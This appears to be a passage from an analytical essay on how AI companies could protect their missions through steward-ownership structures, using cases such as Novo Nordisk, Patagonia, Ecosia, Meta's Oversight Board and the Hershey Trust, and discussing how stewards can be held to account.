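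The dispute was about how to run the business, so it doesn't show that a foundation would act as firmly to protect patients at the expense of profit. It also made the board less independent. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* acknowledged that only two of the five directors elected by shareholders now counted as independent, and said the board intended to have at least four by March 2026.

Majken Schultz chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, another large Danish foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg. Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, quotes her as saying that she would never do what Sørensen did. She thinks a foundation should instead make its "red lines" clear to the company in advance.

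The Novo Nordisk Foundation cannot amend the company's articles alone. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. If every shareholder took part, the foundation would need support from owners of another 39% of the capital. The other shareholders cannot amend the articles without the foundation either, because it has more than three-quarters of the votes. Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* explains that the foundation has a duty to keep its controlling stake, so the other shareholders cannot buy it out.

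### A trust that owns the votes and a charity that gets the profits

In 2022, Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the American outdoor-clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave the company away. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the stock. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights climate change and protects land, received the other 98% as nonvoting shares. It also receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest. News reports at the time put the company's value at about $3 billion and its yearly profits at about $100 million.

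Anthropic's trust is also a purpose trust, but it elects only a majority of the directors. The Patagonia trust elects all of Patagonia's directors and must approve any change to the company's charter, so no investor can outvote it or bargain with it. The Chouinard family and their advisers guide the trust, and customers and staff have no vote. If the trustees neglected the mission, the nonprofit would still receive Patagonia's profits but could not replace the directors.

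The Chouinards could do this because the company was already profitable and they owned all of it, so they had no outside investors to persuade. Patagonia could still sell non-voting shares, but the investors who bought them would get some of the profits meant for the cause.

### A veto over the sale

Golden shares became well known in the 1980s, when the British government privatised companies such as Rolls-Royce and kept a special share in each so that it could block a foreign takeover. A foundation can hold the same kind of share to protect a company's mission.

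Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects. In 2018 its owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave up their right to sell the company for a profit or to take profits out of it. They gave a share with veto rights, called a golden share, to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes this model, known as steward-ownership. In the foundation's usual design, the golden share carries about 1% of the votes and lets the foundation block a sale or any change to the rules on profits. People who work in the business hold the remaining votes. Managers, rather than an outside body, are usually in charge of a steward-owned company.

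A golden shareholder has little to do in most years and needs hardly any staff. It also has few chances to interfere, which makes founders more willing to accept the arrangement. But it can block only the decisions its veto covers. If Ecosia's managers ran the company badly without trying to sell it, the Purpose Foundation could do very little.

Ecosia earns its money from search advertising and has not needed billions of dollars for computing power. An AI company could give a foundation a golden share to block any sale, without limiting investors' profits as Ecosia does. Investors would probably still pay less for their shares, because they often make their money when a larger company buys the start-up.

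### A founder who cannot lose a vote

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every director and block any takeover. Investors have still bought Meta's shares, so the structure has not kept the company from raising money.

A founder with this much power can ignore the stock market for years, which helps a mission that costs money at first. But the mission lasts only as long as the founder believes in it. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in an essay that Meta should release its AI models for anyone to download and modify. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released this way. He may have had good reasons, since more capable models carry greater risks. But nobody outside the company had any say in the change, and shareholders who objected could not have outvoted him.

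Founder control also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to its mission after the founder is gone. Zuckerberg's shares will pass to whomever he chooses, and the new owners may have other plans for Meta. Craigslist's owners also worried about what would happen to their company after them.

### A company with no shares

The British health insurer Bupa has been a company limited by guarantee since 1947. Members of such a company each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. They elect the directors but receive no dividends. Bupa reinvests its profits, and it has no shares for a bidder to buy.

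Bupa's members are a small group of people with no financial interest in the company, and customers do not become members by buying insurance. This avoids the low turnout of a mass election, but somebody has to choose the members. Under Britain's model articles for companies of this type, the directors must approve each application for membership. A board that follows this rule can admit its friends and turn away its critics, and the members will have little inclination to replace it.

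Members can usually amend the articles with three-quarters of the votes cast. In some companies, they could vote to remove a ban on distributing profits and then divide the assets among themselves. An AI company that chose this form would have to specify who can become a member and make such a ban harder to remove.

The bigger difficulty is raising money. Bupa can borrow because customers pay premiums every month. An AI developer may lose money for years, and lenders normally want shareholders to bear the first losses. OpenAI faced a similar problem as a nonprofit and created for-profit subsidiaries to solve it.

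### Councils with no power over directors

A company that does not want to share control can set up an advisory council. In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to discuss the ethics of its AI work, and planned four meetings for the year. Employees petitioned for the removal of two members. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it.

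*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses this failure to argue that a company should take more care over the first appointments, for example by leaving them to a special committee with enough time and expertise. The paper also describes how Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a plan in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members publicly resigned. A public resignation can embarrass a company, but members can only do it once, and the company can then appoint a new board, as Axon did within the year.

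Meta's Oversight Board has more power than either. It reviews Meta's decisions on whether to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual cases. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions. The board had 22 part-time members at the time. Meta funds a purpose trust and appoints its trustees, and the trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members. The board's budget was $20 million a year, and Meta paid the trust several years' funding in advance, so it could not punish an unwelcome ruling by stopping the next payment. In 2022 Meta promised the trust a further $150 million.

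Meta's Oversight Board has overruled the company in most of the cases it has decided, but its recommendations on general policy are not binding. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful content. In April the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and asked it to study their effects on human rights. Meta had to obey the board's rulings on the posts under review, but could keep the new policy. An AI company with a similar board might have to withdraw one harmful chatbot answer but remain free to release its next model.

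Schuett and colleagues organise the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, its way of making decisions and its resources. Several of their points apply equally to stewards:

- An outside body is more independent and can bind the company by contract, but it gets information more slowly than a team of employees.
- The company should be able to remove a member only for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how the member decided a case.
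- A high quorum or voting threshold can bias a board towards doing nothing. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.
- Reports from managers may be too positive and those from whistleblowers too negative, so the board should compare several sources.

Even when an outside ethics board's decisions are binding, the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks its contract with the board is liability for the breach. The paper describes ethics boards as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other safeguards. It also suggests further research on letting an ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors, which would turn the ethics board into a stewardship board.

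### A safety committee of the company board

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) doubt that unusual structures work. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found that OpenAI's safety experts kept resigning after the crisis of November 2023. They think this suggests that OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a business was ineffective. They propose a more conventional solution, in which American states would amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

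The committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and handles complaints about them. The safety committee would recommend a system for complying with safety rules, require regular audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money but think the danger justifies it.

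A legal requirement would have a clear advantage over a stewardship board because it would apply even to companies whose founders have no interest in safety. It would also put technical knowledge on the company board, which a trust of economists and charity executives may struggle to provide, and the members would see the board papers.

But the proposal doesn't change who chooses the directors, so investors who dislike a strict committee can elect different experts. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents start-up investors, publish a list of possible candidates, which would give investors some influence before any election. On a board of seven, the other four directors could also outvote the committee unless the law gave it a veto. And if only some states adopted the rule, a company could move to another state, as The Trade Desk did when it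 left Delaware for Nevada. A federal law would avoid this problem. A stewardship board could strengthen such a committee by choosing its members.

### Do foundation-owned companies perform worse?

Investors might reasonably fear that people with no financial stake will run a company badly. The directors of Danish foundations are an extreme case. Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018) found that these directors were 64 years old on average and received average pay of about $13,000 a year, with no bonus for profits. Most foundation boards choose their own members, and outsiders can rarely remove them. Standard economic theory predicts that such directors will let managers waste money.

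The evidence does not support this prediction. *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013) compared 121 foundation-owned Danish companies, most of them unlisted, with listed Nordic companies. It paired each foundation-owned company with the comparison company closest in size in the same industry. The main measure was return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. Among listed companies, those with foundation owners earned 10.2% and the others 6.6%. When the unlisted companies were included, the foundation-owned group did worse than its matches. Profits fluctuated less under foundation ownership in every comparison, and average sales growth was lower.

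Some of the pairs were poorly matched. Carlsberg was paired with a much smaller Finnish brewery, and Novo Nordisk had no convincing match. The draft therefore concluded only that foundation-owned companies do not obviously underperform.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied a larger international sample of 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them controlled by foundations. It matched companies by industry and size, then adjusted for differences such as age, debt and sales growth. Foundation-owned companies had a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, and investors valued them more highly relative to their assets. The advantage was larger in the life sciences, where customers find it hard to judge a product's quality. People who use or live with AI models have the same difficulty, so the result is encouraging for AI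 companies, but only by analogy. Several foundations paid for the research, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk.

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked which foundations make good owners. They studied 110 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored each on six features that separate the foundation from the company, such as separate offices, outside shareholders and few shared directors. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%. Results were best when one or two people sat on both boards, and worse than average when nobody did.

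Distance may not have caused all of this difference, because a profitable company can more easily afford separate offices and attract outside shareholders. But the 1998 scores also predicted profits five to ten years later, which makes it less likely that profits simply produced the distance. At OpenAI, the foundation and the company share far more than two directors.

### Why this evidence may not apply to AI companies

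Founders decide which companies foundations get to own, and they rarely create a foundation for a failing company. Schröder and Thomsen call the choice "clearly non-random", but they argue that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could predict profits so far ahead. This is a fair answer to the idea that early success explains all of the companies' later performance. Still, a founder who plans for the long term may also have left behind loyal customers, a good brand and careful managers, and these advantages can last for decades.

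The comparison group also changes, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable Danish companies that have ordinary shareholders, and these companies then leave the stock exchange and the data. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the data.

In one group of Danish foundation-owned companies, no founder chose foundation ownership. From 1988, Danish law let savings banks become stock companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that did so, only six survived to 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the directors felt less responsible because they were not continuing a famous founder's work. The law also required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, which made it hard for the foundations to supervise the banks. The group is small and the crisis was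 a bad time for banking, but these banks are a warning that foundation ownership alone does not produce good management.

A high return on assets can also hide a shortage of money. Suppose a company has three possible projects that cost $100 million each and would earn 20%, 12% and 8% a year. If it can raise $300 million at a cost of 6%, it should do all three and earn $40 million a year, an average return of 13.3%. But if its foundation would lose control by raising more than $100 million, the company might do only the first project. Its return would then be higher, at 20%, but it would earn only $20 million a year.

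AI companies need more outside money than the Danish companies did, and they need it earlier. The average company in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had assets of a little over $500 million, while Microsoft alone put $10 billion into OpenAI in early 2023. Most of the Danish companies had proven products before a foundation took over, and their founders could give away shares they already owned. AI companies need outside money while they are still developing the technology, so investors can demand terms before the mission has any protection. The studies also measured profits and growth, so they don't show whether foundations keep companies to a purpose when it costs money.

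### When another arrangement suits better

A stewardship board is useful mainly to a company that needs a lot of outside capital and whose founders do not want to depend on investors, or on themselves, to protect the mission. Other companies may do better with a simpler arrangement.

Founders who still own all or most of a profitable company can give their shares to a foundation or a purpose trust. The new owner then controls the whole company board, so the founders don't have to negotiate over individual seats. A foundation is the better choice if the company may later sell shares to the public, since Novo Nordisk has shown that a foundation can control a publicly traded company. A trust like Patagonia's suits founders who want all the profits to serve the cause and expect the business to pay for its own growth.

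A golden share is cheaper than a stewardship board and leaves less room for dispute, so it makes sense when founders trust the managers and mainly fear a takeover. It suits a small AI company that sells a specialised product and can cover its costs from revenue. It would be a poor choice for a company building very powerful models, where the managers' own decisions could do the most harm.

Founder control is most useful in the first few years, when the company changes direction often and outside stewards would know too little to help. The founders can set a date in the charter for transferring their power to stewards, because they may never give it up if they wait until they feel ready.

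An organisation that tests AI models or sets safety standards can do without shareholders. It needs people to trust its judgment more than it needs capital, so it could be a company limited by guarantee, with members from universities, consumer groups and industry. A cooperative makes more sense when users want much the same thing and can pay for it themselves. For example, a group of hospitals might share one AI system for reading scans.

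Some companies only need better advice. An ethics council can help a board that is willing to listen, and a panel like Meta's Oversight Board can settle individual complaints faster than a body that chooses directors. A safety committee gives the board expertise it may lack. All three can work alongside a stewardship board, but none of them alone stops investors or founders from replacing directors who act on the advice.

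## Who holds the stewards to account?

Stewards will hesitate to oppose investors who can dismiss them. But if nobody can dismiss them, they may keep their seats despite being wrong for years, neglecting the work or growing too close to the managers they oversee. Most ways of reducing one of these dangers make the other worse.

Charities have long had this problem, because their trustees often choose their own successors and gain nothing when the charity does well. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner said of such boards that "the carrot is missing along with the stick" (quoted in Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*).

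### The case against self-appointed guardians

The fullest argument against stewards who answer only to themselves is in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). They call such stewards "agents without principals". An agent normally acts for someone who can replace them, but these stewards act for society, which has no way to replace them.

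Most critics expect such stewards to do too little, because they will eventually give in to pressure from investors, partners and staff. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. A company can measure profit and reward people for it, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot give stewards an incentive to pursue that benefit well. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for the risk that stewards may both harm investors and set back their own mission.

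Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales in Israeli settlements, and its parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. During the dispute, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. At OpenAI, the directors who dismissed Sam Altman nearly destroyed the company, and some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

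Fried and Reiter also explain why the good financial results of foundation-owned companies should not reassure investors in OpenAI. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for research out of the company's profits, so it wants much the same thing as other shareholders. OpenAI's foundation, however, may have to stop a profitable project because the project is dangerous.

They prefer a safeguard they call a "kill switch", an investor override like the one at Anthropic, and predict that few companies will choose stewards without one. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

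Fried and Reiter concede that two cases are not many. Both are also open to other readings. Unilever's investors had concerns besides the ice cream business, including a failed £50 billion bid for a consumer-health business that many of them disliked. In both cases the stewards also lost because other people could get around them. With more power, they might have achieved what they wanted while hurting investors, and Fried and Reiter would not count that as a failure of the structure. But good stewards should know the limits of their power before they start a fight, and OpenAI's directors apparently did not know theirs.

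The strongest reply is that investors could use the kill switch to dismiss careful stewards as easily as reckless ones, and do so in good conscience. Fried and Reiter expect that investors would not use it when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. But in a serious dispute, investors and stewards would probably disagree about how great the risk was, and investors who stand to make billions from a release have a strong reason to believe the lower estimate.

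Fried and Reiter accept that an override weakens stewards and say they don't know whether society would be better off if OpenAI had one. They define accountability as investors' power to replace the stewards. Their paper is a good argument that somebody should have that power, but courts, public officials and the groups that stewards represent could hold it too.

### The Hershey Trust

A public official held a board of trustees to account in Pennsylvania in 2002, with mixed results. Milton Hershey, founder of the chocolate company, had also set up a boarding school for poor children and a charitable trust to pay for it. The trust owned about 30% of the Hershey Company's shares and controlled more than three-quarters of the votes.

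The trustees wanted to sell Hershey because the trust had too much of its money in one stock. Their investment adviser testified that this made the trust's portfolio twice as risky as that of a typical university. The state attorney general's office had urged them to diversify. When the Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on 25 July, Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

Residents of Hershey feared that a buyer would cut jobs and close the old factory. The company's chief executive, the school's alumni association and six former trustees also objected. So did both main candidates for governor, including the attorney general, Mike Fisher.

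Fisher asked the local court that supervised the trust to stop the sale. He conceded that the trust should diversify, but argued that the public was the real beneficiary of any charitable trust and that a sale would hurt the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its own purpose, and that the trust deed named only the school. The judge sided with Fisher on 4 September and temporarily blocked the sale.

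Legal experts expected the trustees to win their appeal, but the trustees called off the sale before the court ruled. By then the chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. On 17 September the trustees considered a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. They rejected it and every other bid by ten votes to seven. The next day the appeals court upheld the judge's order, and the shares closed at $65.

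In November Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. By then he had lost the election, after running advertisements that claimed he had saved more than 6,000 jobs. Pennsylvania also changed its law to require charitable trustees to consider a big employer's importance to its community. If the attorney general challenged the sale of a company they controlled, the trustees now had to prove that the sale was necessary.

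Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, and put the cost to the trust at about $850 million. They compared the share price's movement with what the wider market would predict. Share prices don't measure harm to the town, where a buyer might have made some of its gains by cutting jobs. But the trustees' duty was to the school, and they lost their seats after trying to carry it out.

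Only the attorney general could act, because the other shareholders could not outvote the trust. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later confirmed that even the school's alumni association had no right to sue the trustees. But an elected official has a reason to please voters, and the school's 1,700 pupils were too young to vote. Klick and Sitkoff note that political cynics see attorneys general as aspiring governors.

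When a charity is not in the news, the more common problem is that the state attorney general neglects it. Most state attorneys general assign few or no lawyers to charities. Pennsylvania's office made an agreement with the Hershey trustees in 2003 to limit self-dealing and another in 2013 to limit pay. Before the second agreement, one trustee, a former state attorney general, had reportedly earned about $500,000 a year from three related boards, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*.

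Critics told the Philadelphia Inquirer that questionable spending continued after both agreements (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust*, 2016). A third agreement in 2016 required half of the trustees to leave. Attorney General Kathleen Kane could not announce it because she had lost her law licence while under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it (Nonprofit Issues, *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*).

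An AI company's purpose would give a politically ambitious attorney general even more room to intervene. Fisher had to argue that a trust for a school was really a trust for the public. If the purpose is already "the benefit of humanity", an attorney general could plausibly use it to keep a data centre open in a town with many undecided voters. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won useful conditions from OpenAI, but they are elected officials too, and their successors may care less or have different aims.

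### Possible checks and what they cost

| Check | What it can correct | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Stewards who stay too long | Low for a single term, higher if someone can refuse to renew it |
| Staggered renewal | A sudden takeover of the stewardship board | Low |
| Recall by the group that chose the steward | A steward who ignores that group | High, because stewards start to act as delegates |
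| Removal for cause | Misconduct, hidden conflicts and absence | Low if someone neutral decides |
| Override with a high threshold | A stewardship board that keeps making bad decisions | High if investors can use it quickly |
| Court or public enforcer | Decisions that break the stewards' own rules | Depends on the enforcer's motives |
| Published reasons | Careless or self-serving decisions | Low, though stewards may avoid unpopular choices |
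| Outside review | Idleness and poor work | Low if reviewers can only report |

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and need their colleagues' votes to continue, so a majority can remove a dissenter within a year. A non-renewable five-year term would avoid this. If one of five seats opened each year, anyone who gained control of the selection process would need three years to fill a majority.

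A founder should set term limits at the start, because an owner can clear out a board by imposing them retroactively, as at Ben & Jerry's. Someone outside the board also has to enforce the limits. Fortune (2016) reported allegations that the Hershey trustees had disregarded their own term limits.

Recall is most dangerous in the middle of a dispute. If OpenAI's staff had been able to recall directors in November 2023, they would probably have done so within days. A rule could require two-thirds of the group's votes and a ninety-day wait to give a steward time to explain an unpopular decision. This would prevent a recall vote from adding to the pressure during a dispute, though staff could still resign.

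Removal for cause needs a list of causes, such as fraud, an undeclared conflict of interest or repeated absence. It also needs someone to judge each case. An independent arbitrator would be better than managers, who have an interest in finding a steward guilty, or fellow stewards, who may protect a friend.

An override is the hardest check to design, because investors may want it either to replace stewards who have repeatedly done the job badly or to win the current argument. A delay helps separate the two. Suppose the stewards block a model in June, and investors with 85% of the votes can replace them only after twelve months' public notice. The investors could not replace the stewards in time to save that release, but they could still remove bad stewards eventually. Captured or incompetent stewards would also get another year, so a court should be able to suspend them in an emergency.

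OpenAI's investors have a limited check on its board. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares that the foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. The foundation can appoint each director, so investors could presumably remove a director but not choose the replacement.

Courts can help only if someone has the right to sue. Fried and Reiter report that Anthropic's trust allows enforcement by groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Those shareholders might not object if the trustees neglect the public. Jersey, an island with a large trust industry, requires every non-charitable purpose trust to have an enforcer, whose job is to hold the trustees to the purpose. An AI company could give that role to a retired judge or a research institute and provide a budget for legal fees.

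Outside review reduces stewards' independence very little. Hershey's 2016 agreement introduced mandatory performance evaluations, according to JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement*. At an AI company, a small panel could read the stewards' minutes every three years, interview directors and safety staff, and publish its findings. The charter could also allow an override vote only after the panel had found serious failings. Investors would then have to persuade a panel with no money at stake before they could dismiss anyone.

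By contrast, loops found that Anthropic's trust does not have to make public filings about itself. The trust could easily improve on this by publishing an annual statement of how often the trustees met, whom they considered for the company board and why they chose the person they appointed.

### What stewards need to do the job

Stewards who seem idle may be short of time. Several of Anthropic's trustees have run large organisations while serving. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and planned to stay until July (Anthropic, 2026). Such people bring experience and contacts, but they can't also read hundreds of pages of test results before every release. A steward at a leading AI company probably needs at least one or two paid days a week, and much more in a crisis.

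Stewards also need staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A few full-time researchers working only for the trustees would help more with AI safety than another eminent trustee. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives the trust a modest amount for expenses. Five part-time stewards, six staff and outside advisers might cost $5 million a year, a quarter of the budget of Meta's Oversight Board. The company should pay several years in advance, as Meta did.

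Some of that money should go to the stewards' own lawyers, because the company's lawyers would represent the company in a dispute over the stewards' powers. Stewards should hire lawyers before any dispute, while the company may still agree to fix a badly written clause. Ben & Jerry's independent directors learned only in court, twenty-six years after the sale, that the merger agreement did not let them sue on the company's behalf.

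Anthropic's trustees reportedly receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. OpenAI's directors had less information in 2022, when they reportedly learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. But Anthropic writes the reports its trustees receive, so stewards should also be able to see the raw results, question the testers with no manager present, and pay an outside laboratory to repeat a test.

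Staff need a way to reach the stewards without going through managers or the company's email system, and confidentiality agreements have to allow this explicitly. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists reported it. A whistleblower may be mistaken or have a grudge, so the stewards' staff should check each claim before anyone acts on it. They should also tell the whistleblower what they found, because people who hear nothing will probably go to the press or stop reporting problems.

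### Pay, shares and conflicts of interest

Pay creates a smaller version of the accountability dilemma. Unpaid stewards may neglect the job, while very well-paid ones may avoid offending anyone who could take that pay away. Bonuses will not help, because nobody can measure the result they would reward. A flat cash fee for a single term is the simplest answer, as long as managers cannot change it. Hershey's 2016 agreement capped trustees' pay at $110,000 a year, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). That is reasonable for a day or two a week, but few experts would give up a job in AI for it.

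Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested" in its prospectus. Stewards can't be disinterested if they own the company's shares, but banning those shares isn't enough. A steward with a large stake in a competitor might gain from delaying a release, and one with shares in a chip supplier might gain from speeding it up. The ban should also cover shares in major competitors, suppliers and customers, and it should apply to the steward's immediate family. Broad index funds are harmless enough to allow.

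Staff stewards are a harder case, because most employees of an AI company already own shares in it. The company could buy out a new steward's shares at the current price, but few people will accept that if they expect the price to double. Staff could instead elect a former employee who has sold their shares. That steward would know the company well and have no manager to fear, though their knowledge would soon go out of date.

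A steward's other jobs can matter as much as any shares they hold. Hershey's 2016 agreement kept a ban on anyone sitting on all three related Hershey boards at once, according to FOX43 (2016). A waiting period of perhaps two years would rule out moves like Cuéllar's from Anthropic's trust to its management.

Donations can also create a conflict of interest. People who run charities often make good stewards, but they may hope the company or its founders will donate to their charities. For example, Anthropic's co-founders plan to give away most of their equity, and the chair of its trust runs a global health charity. The simplest rule would forbid the company and its founders from donating to a steward's employer while the steward is in office.

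The usual remedy for other conflicts is for the steward to stay out of the vote, but this can shift power between groups of stewards. Suppose a stewardship board has four user stewards, three staff stewards and two partner stewards, and needs five votes to block a contract. If the contract is with the partner stewards' own employer, both should step aside, leaving seven voters. If the threshold stays at five, blocking the contract requires votes from both user and staff stewards. If it falls to four, a majority of those still voting, the user stewards can block the contract alone. The charter should say which rule applies, or name substitutes with no stake in the contract to vote in the partner stewards' place.
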